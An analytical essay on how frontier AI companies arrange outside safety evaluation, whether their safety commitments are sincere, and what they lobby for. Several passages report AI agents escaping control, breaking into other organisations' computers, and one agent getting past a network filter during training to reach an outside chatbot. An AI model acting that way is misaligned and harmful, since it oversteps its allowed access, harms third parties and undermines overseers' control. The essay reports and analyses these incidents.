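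People who worry about different AI harms agreed on much of what outside evaluators need. More than 100 of them signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), including Geoffrey Hinton, who warns about extinction, and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League. The signatories wanted companies to give evaluators the same access as highly privileged employees. They also wanted evaluators to keep editorial control, take no payment that depended on their findings, and have funding that would continue after an unflattering report. Staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio also signed. These organisations assess AI companies' models, so they had an interest in better terms for themselves.

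The companies wanted more control. Four days later, OpenAI published its own principles, which included time to fix problems before evaluators published them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such a delay is common in computer security, where early publication can help attackers. But Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more open.

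By mid-November each company had announced terms with several evaluators.

| Evaluator and company | What the evaluator can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Its findings, with no veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public |
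| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for reviewing one chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; interviews with staff whom OpenAI approves | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
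| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected alignment tests | A report under its own editorial control, but nothing about models OpenAI uses only internally |

METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to the September pledge. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't own its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the financial part, but its team is harder to call operationally independent because it works on Anthropic's computers and with Anthropic's permission.

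Anthropic's agreement with Accenture raises the more familiar problem of payment, because Anthropic directly pays the consulting firm for work on testing safeguards and models' behaviour. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, does the work. Anthropic said there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Accenture is so large that its survival can hardly depend on Anthropic's fees. But it also sells services built on Anthropic's models under a partnership announced in December 2025, and the forum's letter says evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

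OpenAI's agreements give evaluators less access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The six-week pilot begins in December, and OpenAI approves the staff who take part. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce cannot publish results about internal models, which is a serious limit because a company may use a powerful model itself for months before releasing it. This is partly offset by an arrangement under which Transluce will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can take disputes there.

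Apollo Research accepted an unusual rule that it can't publish information that depends on what an OpenAI employee said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces the terms, which allow Apollo to say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also makes interviews much less useful for reporting undocumented problems.

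In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that evaluators had no access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards existed yet, that it expected to deepen the relationships and that evaluators could ask to speak to other employees. Staff may be wary of talking to them, since OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, two of whom said they were dismissed for communicating with evaluators.

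Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argued that an investigation isn't truly independent if OpenAI has the final say on much of what the investigators examine. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms the evaluators published support much of the criticism. Mowshowitz was more favourable. He welcomed the choice of evaluators and the fact that nobody had forced OpenAI into the assessment, but concluded that it didn't meet Altman's pledge.

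Goodfire, the fourth organisation, looks more like a contractor than an evaluator. It will analyse what happens inside OpenAI's models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, though it plans to publish some of its findings. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion, according to a report by The Information that Mowshowitz relays. Goodfire's work may make the models safer, but the public should give more weight to a report from an organisation without such ties.

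The agreements also leave out most of the harms that cost companies money. OpenAI's first assessments cover alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. METR, for instance, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. None of the announced assessments examines copyright, job loss or biased decisions by customers who use the models. This emphasis is understandable, because the pledges followed incidents in which AI agents escaped control. Still, a company could pass every assessment without learning more about how its products affect job applicants.

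### When the inspected firm chooses the inspector

Inspectors can fail when they depend on the firms they inspect, as financial auditing shows. Koivula and Tlaie recount that Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, ignored signs of fraud there while earning millions of dollars from the company in consulting fees. They also cite research on financial auditing in which such incentives biased findings in management's favour even without outright fraud.

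Credit-rating agencies have a similar problem. They once charged the investors who used their ratings, but since the 1970s they have mostly charged the companies whose bonds they rate. A company can ask several agencies for an opinion and hire the most generous. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006, according to the commission that investigated the financial crisis for Congress. Honest mistakes about house prices explain some of the downgrades, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of payment alone.

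Non-profit evaluators that refuse payment avoid the worst of these incentives, but Anthropic and OpenAI still choose who assesses them. A company could pick the evaluator whose methods are most likely to produce reassuring results, much as drug companies picked cardiologists in the case the selection model is based on.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that different rules would help. Industrial plants there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors regularly reported readings just under the legal limit when the true ones were higher. Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned some plants an auditor at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then polluted less. The changes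 were tested together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. Pollution measurements are also much easier to repeat than measurements of an AI model's tendency to deceive people.

Pooled funding for AI evaluators would copy one part of that package. It has a precedent in Germany, where more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865. The association grew into the TÜV system, which now certifies cars and medical devices. The owners paid for inspection together, so no single owner could easily punish an inspector. Pooling works less well with only a few very large companies, which might all dislike the same finding.

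Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy non-profit Fathom, wants governments to license independent verification organisations, an idea included in several draft laws. He told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on the big companies for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". Fathom promotes the scheme and helped to draft one of the bills, so he isn't a neutral judge of it. Licensing alone wouldn't solve the problem if companies could still choose their own evaluator from among the licensed organisations. Random assignment would prevent that, and a legal right of access would let evaluators publish damaging reports without losing access.

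Evaluators would also need more people and better methods. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days on site investigating the Hugging Face attack. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, and one of the investigators said the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident. Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research warned in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that even careful tests may reveal little about how a model will behave outside the test. An evaluator with secure funding and full access could therefore still give a dangerous model a clean report by mistake, and the company could quote that report in good faith.

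## Whether companies' safety commitments are sincere

Nobody can observe whether a company's executives believe their own warnings, though an outside evaluator can examine its models and records. The best available indirect evidence is what the executives said before they had AI companies and what the companies have since given up for safety.

### The case against a plot

In October 2026 Scott Alexander called it "clearly false" on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that AI companies warn about extinction to advertise their products, distract people from near-term harms or get their competitors banned. He argued that experts without ties to the big companies are just as worried, that the executives voiced the same fears before they had AI companies, and that any such plot would be incredibly dumb.

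Spreading fear of extinction as marketing would be a dumb plot because the warnings invite restrictions, perhaps including the June 2026 ban on foreign users of Anthropic's newest models. Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, adds that companies discourage current employees from talking about extinction, mostly through cultural pressure and sometimes by withholding permission. If the companies wanted to use the fear as marketing, they would presumably encourage employees to talk about it.

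But a company might want only its chief executive to deliver the message, so that it can control the wording and timing. Companies also sometimes adopt foolish plans, so the likelihood that a plan would backfire is only weak evidence that no company had such a plan. Alexander's other two arguments matter more.

### How worried independent experts are

Alexander's main evidence about experts is a survey by AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that has received money from donors worried about existential risk. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports that in December 2024 AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published in one of six leading AI venues the year before. About 10% replied, and after removing people it had invited by mistake, the group analysed 1,580 responses.

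Alexander reports the results correctly. Of the 1,489 people who answered a question about the risk, 51% saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. But the median answer was exactly 10%, so at most half gave a higher number. "Over half" is true only if it includes people who chose exactly 10%, a convenient round number for someone who is unsure.

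With a response rate this low, worried researchers may be overrepresented. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues checked for this bias in the 2023 round of the survey, which had 2,778 participants, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Answers also depend on how the questions are worded, as AI Impacts acknowledges in its *FAQ*, so it asks about several topics in more than one way. In the 2024 round, researchers gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Since the answers to two such similar questions differ by 56 years, researchers' views about extinction are probably imprecise too.

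The survey also can't show that outsiders are "just as" concerned as company employees, because, according to Portfolio, it probably underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, who now publish less in those venues. But it does show that many people with nothing to gain from a company's valuation take the risk seriously.

However, more of those researchers worry about other things. In the same survey, 83% thought AI helping to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. In a different study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open question. A critic could accept all these results and still complain that companies emphasise the wrong danger.

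In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed. But the study's examples of a catastrophe included a loss of more than $100 billion, which a cyberattack could cause without threatening humanity's survival. False information was among the five risks the experts rated most severe.

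Alexander also lists people who left companies and kept warning about AI, some at considerable cost. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he quit in 2024, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic in September 2026. He evidently still had equity in some company, since Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* that he pledged to donate it.

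Others on the list are less independent than they look. Geoffrey Hinton worked at Google until 2023. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a non-profit, but now sits on OpenAI's board, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). But not everyone with a financial interest in AI voices alarm. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried.

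### Warnings that came before the companies

In February 2015, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Alexander points out that this was ten months before Altman started OpenAI, which is correct counting from its launch in December. Altman had no AI company to promote in February, but emails from Elon Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI show that he was already proposing an AI laboratory to Musk in May, only three months after the post.

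In October 2014, Musk said that "we are summoning the demon" with AI. He had already invested in two AI companies, DeepMind and Vicarious, which he said he did to keep an eye on the technology. Tesla also announced its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, that month. Alexander is therefore wrong to date the remark to before Musk had any business ventures in the field. The mistake doesn't weaken Alexander's argument much, because small stakes in other people's companies would give Musk little reason to frighten the public.

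Dario Amodei's record is more useful because it includes proposals as well as fears. He took part in a long debate about superintelligence in October 2013, when he didn't work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and hoped they could cooperate. The New Yorker reported that he hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of laboratories that would eventually coordinate with a body like NATO. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how this would help them raise money and win. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei again called for cooperation between companies and between countries. He was promoting this idea nine years earlier, so he is unlikely to have made it up for Anthropic's share sale.

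This record makes it hard to believe that the executives invented their fear to sell products or hide present-day harms, but it doesn't settle whether the warnings benefit the companies anyway. Mowshowitz (October 2026) noted in *AI #192* that Anthropic's message to investors in its share prospectus differed from its other rhetoric. Someone who was frightened in 2015 may also take the danger less seriously after ten years in which talking about it helped him recruit staff and raise money.

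### When an act is good evidence

Economists call an act a costly signal if it reveals a quality that is otherwise hard to observe. The act has to be manageable for people who have the quality but too difficult or expensive for people who want to fake it. For example, Michael Spence explained in 1973 that employers can infer something about ability from a degree, even if students learn nothing useful, provided that less able people would need too much effort or money to get one.

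For an AI company, let C be the cost of a safety measure and R the reward for appearing responsible, such as investment, recruits and lighter scrutiny. A sincere company also values the safety itself, at V. An insincere company will act only if the reward exceeds the cost. The act therefore separates the two kinds of company only if

R < C ≤ R + V

Suppose that appearing responsible is worth $50 million and that a sincere company values the added safety at $200 million. These figures and the costs below are invented.

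| Act | Cost | Would an insincere company do it? | Would a sincere one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing a statement | Almost nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Halting one training run | $150 million | No | Yes |
| Stopping all training for a year | $5 billion | No | No |

Signing the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* in 2023 is weak evidence that a company is sincere about safety, because the statement doesn't commit signatories to do anything. An executive could sign it and carry on training models as before. A young academic with sceptical colleagues might have risked more by signing.

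Halting a run is more informative, but only if the company has no other reason to halt it. If halting also spares the company lawsuits and bad publicity worth A, the condition becomes

R + A < C ≤ R + A + V

If A were $150 million, halting the run would bring even the insincere company $200 million in benefits at a cost of $150 million. Both kinds of company would halt it, so the decision wouldn't help an observer tell them apart.

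V also depends on competitors. If they would build the same dangerous model anyway, stopping alone improves safety less. If V fell to $50 million, the sincere company in the original example would also carry on, because the benefits of stopping would total only $100 million. So a company's refusal to stop on its own doesn't prove that it is insincere.

### Pauses after accidents

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work in the summer of 2026. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had suspended, for two weeks, some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its September post "Path to Astra". Anthropic reported on 31 August, in "Improving our alignment and security efforts", that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several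 weeks.

These pauses must have hurt the companies, since each was racing the other to release the next model. But the pauses followed incidents in which the companies' agents broke into other organisations' computers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and at the end of that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* calls the attacks by OpenAI's agents "potentially illegal". In the formula, A was large. Even a company that cared nothing about extinction would have wanted to avoid a repeat.

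OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent got past a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India, the company said it would stop other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was allowed to do in internal tests.

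Cancelling a finished product is more expensive than delaying a run, and no regulator is known to have ordered the cancellation. But a model that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, because business customers would be giving it their files and passwords. The loss was also brief, as Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 19 November.

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* mentions the theory that AI companies call for slower development because they want to reduce their enormous capital spending. If so, a long, coordinated slowdown would cost the companies little and would be weak evidence of sincerity. The theory wouldn't explain pauses of a few weeks very well, since a company has to pay for most of its data centres whether it uses them or not.

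A company would show its sincerity most convincingly by stopping a profitable project before an accident and without waiting for its competitors. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks the companies exaggerate how much they need to coordinate and could stop unilaterally, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Anthropic instead released another model, Claude Fable 5.2, and sold shares to the public within about two months of Amodei's call for a slower pace. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reports that Amodei published a second essay in December describing steps Anthropic had taken on its own, but a company gives up much less by taking such steps than by stopping.

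### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department is better evidence of sincerity than any of the pauses, because giving in would have been safer for the business. The company had sought and won Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million, according to Mint. The department wanted to use its models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In late February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, a label that could also scare off military contractors.

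Anthropic risked losing far more than the contracts. Its refusal also helped it, since its chatbot topped Apple's US chart of free apps within days and employees might have left if it had given in. But it could hardly have counted on new customers to make up for a fight with the federal government. Critics also reasonably ask why a company so concerned about military uses sought military work.

Anthropic's dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons fits badly with the theory that companies use distant risks to avoid addressing present ones. Governments already conduct surveillance, and autonomous weapons are a current or near-term concern. Anthropic accepted a large loss over both issues in the same week that it weakened its main promise about catastrophic risk.

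### Promises that gave way

Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, Anthropic had promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place for more dangerous models. A new version, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy centres instead on plans for future safety work and regular risk reports.

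Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that stopping wouldn't help anyone if competitors were racing ahead, and that unilateral commitments no longer made sense. The company also argued that if careful developers paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the world could be less safe. This is a reasonable argument, and it describes the case in which V is small because competitors would build the model anyway.

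But the argument was equally good in 2023, when Anthropic already had competitors and made the promise anyway. The promise barely constrained the company while its models were too weak to trigger it, and it helped Anthropic look more careful than its rivals. Both a sincere company that had misjudged the race and an insincere one that had enjoyed the credit would have dropped it. Anthropic did at least change the policy openly before breaking it.

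OpenAI's best-known safety promise failed sooner. In July 2023 it set up a "Superalignment" team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. News reports often describe this as 20% of all OpenAI's computing power. If its computing power later quadrupled, the promised amount would be only 5% of the total.

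The team apparently didn't receive even that. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024, saying the team had been "struggling for compute" and safety had taken second place to "shiny products". OpenAI closed the team that week, less than a year after announcing it, and said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research. Fortune later reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power.

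OpenAI benefited from the announcement in 2023 but didn't have to provide the computing power until later, when its products needed it too. Companies get credit for almost any pledge before they have to deliver on it, so whether and when they delivered is better evidence of sincerity than the pledge itself. However, the promise OpenAI broke was about long-term risk, which is hard to reconcile with the distraction theory, because a company using such work to draw attention away from present-day harms would have had good reason to keep a famous team well supplied.

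### Staff numbers and safety grades

Companies can't fake spending on staff as easily as publicity, but outsiders have more trouble finding out what they spend. In March 2026, a Bloomberg Opinion column reprinted in Mint reported an estimate that 373 people worked full time on AI safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3.4% of the companies' combined workforce of more than 11,000.

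The companies had declined to give the columnist their own figures, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, for an estimate. It searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news stories and other public sources for people who did safety-related work. The firm will have missed some employees, since not everyone describes their job online, but it counted generously, including people with general titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts and outsiders rewarded for finding bugs.

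OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the figures were too low but wouldn't supply better ones. Anthropic said the estimate of 119 for its own staff "materially understates" the number of people who reduce risks from advanced AI, because safety was part of every key team's work. This is partly plausible, since an engineer who builds security into a model may never call it safety. But by the same argument, a company could count almost anyone. Even if Glass.ai missed half of the safety staff, the share would still be under 7%.

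The count includes both people who try to align future systems and people who try to keep chatbots from making users psychotic. It therefore gives some indication of how small the effort is, but it doesn't show whether companies favour work on long-term risk or how much the staff achieve. The column itself notes that roughly a dozen people did most of DeepMind's prize-winning work on protein folding, in a workforce of about 4,000.

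The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies separately on existential safety and current harms. In the December 2025 edition, none of the eight companies scored above a D for existential safety, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all scored in the C range for current harms. If the companies were prioritizing extinction risk at the expense of present-day harms, their grades for existential safety should be higher than their grades for current harms.

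The comparison has limits because the institute campaigns on existential risk and may grade that subject most strictly. The two grades also measure different things. To do well on existential safety, a company needs a credible plan for controlling AI that is smarter than people, which perhaps nobody has. The grade for current harms depends partly on tests for harmful answers, and companies can improve their results with ordinary engineering.

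A company could also use long-term safety as cover while doing little work on it, as long as the public was convinced. We would expect specialists to give such a company low grades, and the institute's complaint in summer 2026 that safety rhetoric outpaces behaviour also fits this explanation. So the grades count against the idea that serious work on extinction is displacing work on present harms, but companies could still be using talk about extinction as cover.

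### Two kinds of critic

If companies valued fear of extinction as a distraction, they would presumably treat employees who study it better than employees who study bias. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in early October 2026, which suggests that studying long-term risk doesn't do much to protect employees from dismissal.

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on AI safety and alignment. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to The Indian Express (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job, and that it put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside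 safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

In an open letter of 8 October, the three said they had coordinated their outside communication with board members and senior executives. They denied being the source of an article in The Information about new OpenAI model designs that would be harder to monitor. They also said Wang had told an executive when she accidentally clicked on a sensitive email, as Engadget reports. According to Scripps News, the letter said Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

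OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. It said that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, that it encouraged highly critical debate, and that it agreed with the researchers about keeping models monitorable. It also promised to go ahead with outside assessors and announced agreements with several the following month.

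Neither account can be checked, because OpenAI hasn't said what information was involved and the researchers say they weren't told. A company does need to protect secrets, and three people can honestly believe they stayed within the rules when they didn't. But OpenAI had also dismissed two members of the Superalignment team in 2024 over alleged leaks, according to Transformer. An accusation of leaking is convenient for an employer, which can cite confidentiality as a reason not to explain the accusation.

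Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on AI's present-day harms. The paper, which she co-wrote, warned that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, use a lot of energy and learn bias from their training text. Google told her to withdraw it or remove its employees' names. She asked for an explanation and set conditions for staying, and Google replied that it accepted her resignation. Gebru says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work and didn't meet the company's standard for publication. In February 2021, Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had led the ethics team with Gebru, and accused her of taking confidential documents.

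All these researchers had jobs that involved finding problems with their employer's technology, and all fell out with their employer over what they could tell outsiders or how they handled company information. Each time, the company said it objected to the researcher's conduct, not the criticism. This suggests that a company cares less about whether a critic studies bias or extinction than about controlling what the critic tells others.

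But these disputes happened at different companies, six years apart. Gebru wanted to publish a paper about harms from a technology that was becoming central to Google's business, while Korbak was dealing privately with an evaluator that OpenAI had brought in. Companies may also treat the two groups differently in less visible ways, through promotions, budgets or project approvals.

Departures that become public are probably unusual. Employees who leave quietly may have signed agreements not to criticise the company, as OpenAI asked Kokotajlo to do, and others may be waiting until they can sell their shares. Some who do speak out complain about both present-day and future harms. Zoë Hitzig, who left OpenAI in early 2026, warned that it was designing its models to keep people engaged at the expense of their welfare, according to Mint. Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research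 Team, left in February and wrote of constant pressure "to set aside what matters most".

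## What companies ask of lawmakers

A company can drop a voluntary promise, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause, but it has to obey the law. Companies' requests to lawmakers are therefore a stricter test of their aims than their public statements. Three explanations of why companies talk about safety predict different requests.

If the companies talk about catastrophe to deflect attention, we would expect them to support rules on catastrophic risk and fight rules on present-day harms. If they want regulatory capture, they should support rules that cost their rivals more than they cost the companies themselves. If they are only protecting themselves, they should resist any rule that would cost them much, whatever harm it addresses.

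| Explanation | Rules on catastrophic risk | Rules on present-day harms |
|---|---|---|
| Deflection | Support | Resist |
| Capture | Support if rivals bear more of the cost | Support if rivals bear more of the cost |
| Self-protection | Resist | Resist |

A company might support rules against AI catastrophes because it fears one or because it wants to draw attention away from present-day harms, so this support doesn't reveal its motive. Its position on rules about present-day harms is more informative. It also matters what law a proposed rule would replace, because a company could support a mild federal law to get rid of a strict state one.

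### Europe in 2023 and California in 2024

OpenAI's lobbying on the EU's AI Act fits the claim that companies use AI safety to draw attention away from present-day harms. In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that the government should license the most capable models, and later that month he signed the statement on the risk of extinction from AI. TIME reported in June that OpenAI had been lobbying European officials for lighter rules since 2022, when it argued in a paper that its model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. The Act's duties for high-risk systems deal mostly with present-day harms.

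The response to California's SB 1047 is evidence against the claim that AI companies back safety research to draw attention away from present-day harms. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophes, such as cyberattacks that cause at least $500 million in damage. A company that wanted legislators to focus on distant dangers should have welcomed it, but OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it in 2024. OpenAI said such rules belonged at the federal level, although no comparable federal bill was close to passing. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, supported the bill.

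Anthropic first asked for changes to California's SB 1047, including removing the state's power to penalise a company before any harm occurred. After legislators made many of the changes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Newsom vetoed it. Anthropic had helped to weaken the bill, but a company interested only in protecting itself would have opposed it, as other AI companies did.

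A year later Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a narrower California bill that became law. It requires large developers to publish safety policies, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*, Anthropic still preferred federal rules to differing state ones but said AI development would continue whether or not Washington acted. The endorsement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic already published much of what the law requires.

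### How companies influence legislation

Public positions on bills are a small part of lobbying. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture in the United States for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024) and counted how many mentioned each channel of influence.

| Channel | How it works | Experts who mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies influence which problems officials consider | 15 |
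| Advocacy | Companies lobby for or against particular rules | 13 |
| Academic capture | Money and jobs make researchers friendlier to industry | 10 |
| Information management | Companies control what officials learn about the technology | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Officials defer to people they admire | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies influence what journalists report | 7 |

These numbers measure how many experts suspected each channel, not how much it changed any law. The experts worried most that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. The last is the charge of deflecting attention, applied to legislation. The first two are hard to tell apart from the results of ordinary corporate self-protection.

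Trade associations let companies oppose a law without objecting under their own names. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, asked Connecticut's governor in May 2026 to veto a broad AI bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). He signed the bill. Based on its own assumptions, the association also estimates that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through tax revenue from faster AI adoption.

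Anthropic has also increased its lobbying. Mother Jones reports that it spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and at least $90,000 over a year in California to promote policies favourable to data centres. Lobbying for data centres is hard to explain as a safety measure, and residents worried about electricity bills or pollution may well oppose those policies.

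### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress its own draft of a federal AI safety bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic said the draft put the Advanced AI Framework it had published in June into legal form. The framework would cover only companies that develop very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Those companies would have to test their models, publish safety plans, report serious incidents and submit to regular outside evaluation.

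Under the draft bill described in Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, an evaluator who found that a model posed an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The department could then ask a federal district judge in Washington to suspend the model. It couldn't suspend the model alone, and no other federal agency could suspend it at all.

The judge could act only on a foreseeable, imminent danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

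The power to block a model therefore doesn't cover fraud, as Mother Jones pointed out. If criminals used a model to take $10,000 from each of 1,000 people, the loss would be $10 million, or 1% of the $1 billion threshold, and fraud isn't one of the three risks anyway. Discrimination, job loss and copyright violation are also excluded. But the threshold limits only the power to block models. The duties to test and publish would apply regardless, so Mother Jones goes too far in saying the government couldn't regulate a model below the threshold.

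The state rules that the draft would displace suggest it is not deflection, even though the federal power covers catastrophes and ignores everyday harms. The draft would override state rules on disclosing the risks of advanced models, on outside evaluation and on incident reporting. One critic, in comments that thezvi reproduced, said it would replace almost all of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Both laws are mainly about catastrophic risk.

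Anthropic says states could still protect children and whistleblowers, and that their common law on liability, the judge-made law under which people sue for negligence, would remain in force. The families who sued Character.AI would have lost little under such a bill. Displacing other state laws would be a poor way for Anthropic to escape responsibility for present-day harms.

The draft could still weaken protection against present-day harms. New York City requires an independent bias audit before an employer uses automated hiring software, and a court might have to decide whether a federal rule on outside evaluation displaces such requirements. Anthropic says the draft favours the states where its language is ambiguous.

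The ban on other agencies suspending models might also restrict the Federal Trade Commission. In 2021 the commission made Everalbum, a photo app, delete facial recognition algorithms it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. If a court read the ban literally, the commission might not be able to order a large developer to withdraw a model over fraud or privacy violations.

### The FRONTIER Act

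Congress already had a bill much like Anthropic's. In July 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues, two from each party (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Comparing the two bills shows which powers Anthropic would rather the government didn't have.

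| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act, July version |
|---|---|---|
| Who can suspend a model | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The commerce secretary, whose order the developer can challenge |
| Harm required | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Much the same |
| Sources of danger | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, escape from control | Also chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and serious crimes a model commits without human oversight |
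| Outside evaluators | Register with the Commerce Department | Need a government licence |
| Power to write detailed rules | Almost none | Minimum standards for developers' safety plans, within 180 days |
| State rules displaced | Risk disclosure, outside evaluation, incident reporting | New duties on developers in the same three areas |

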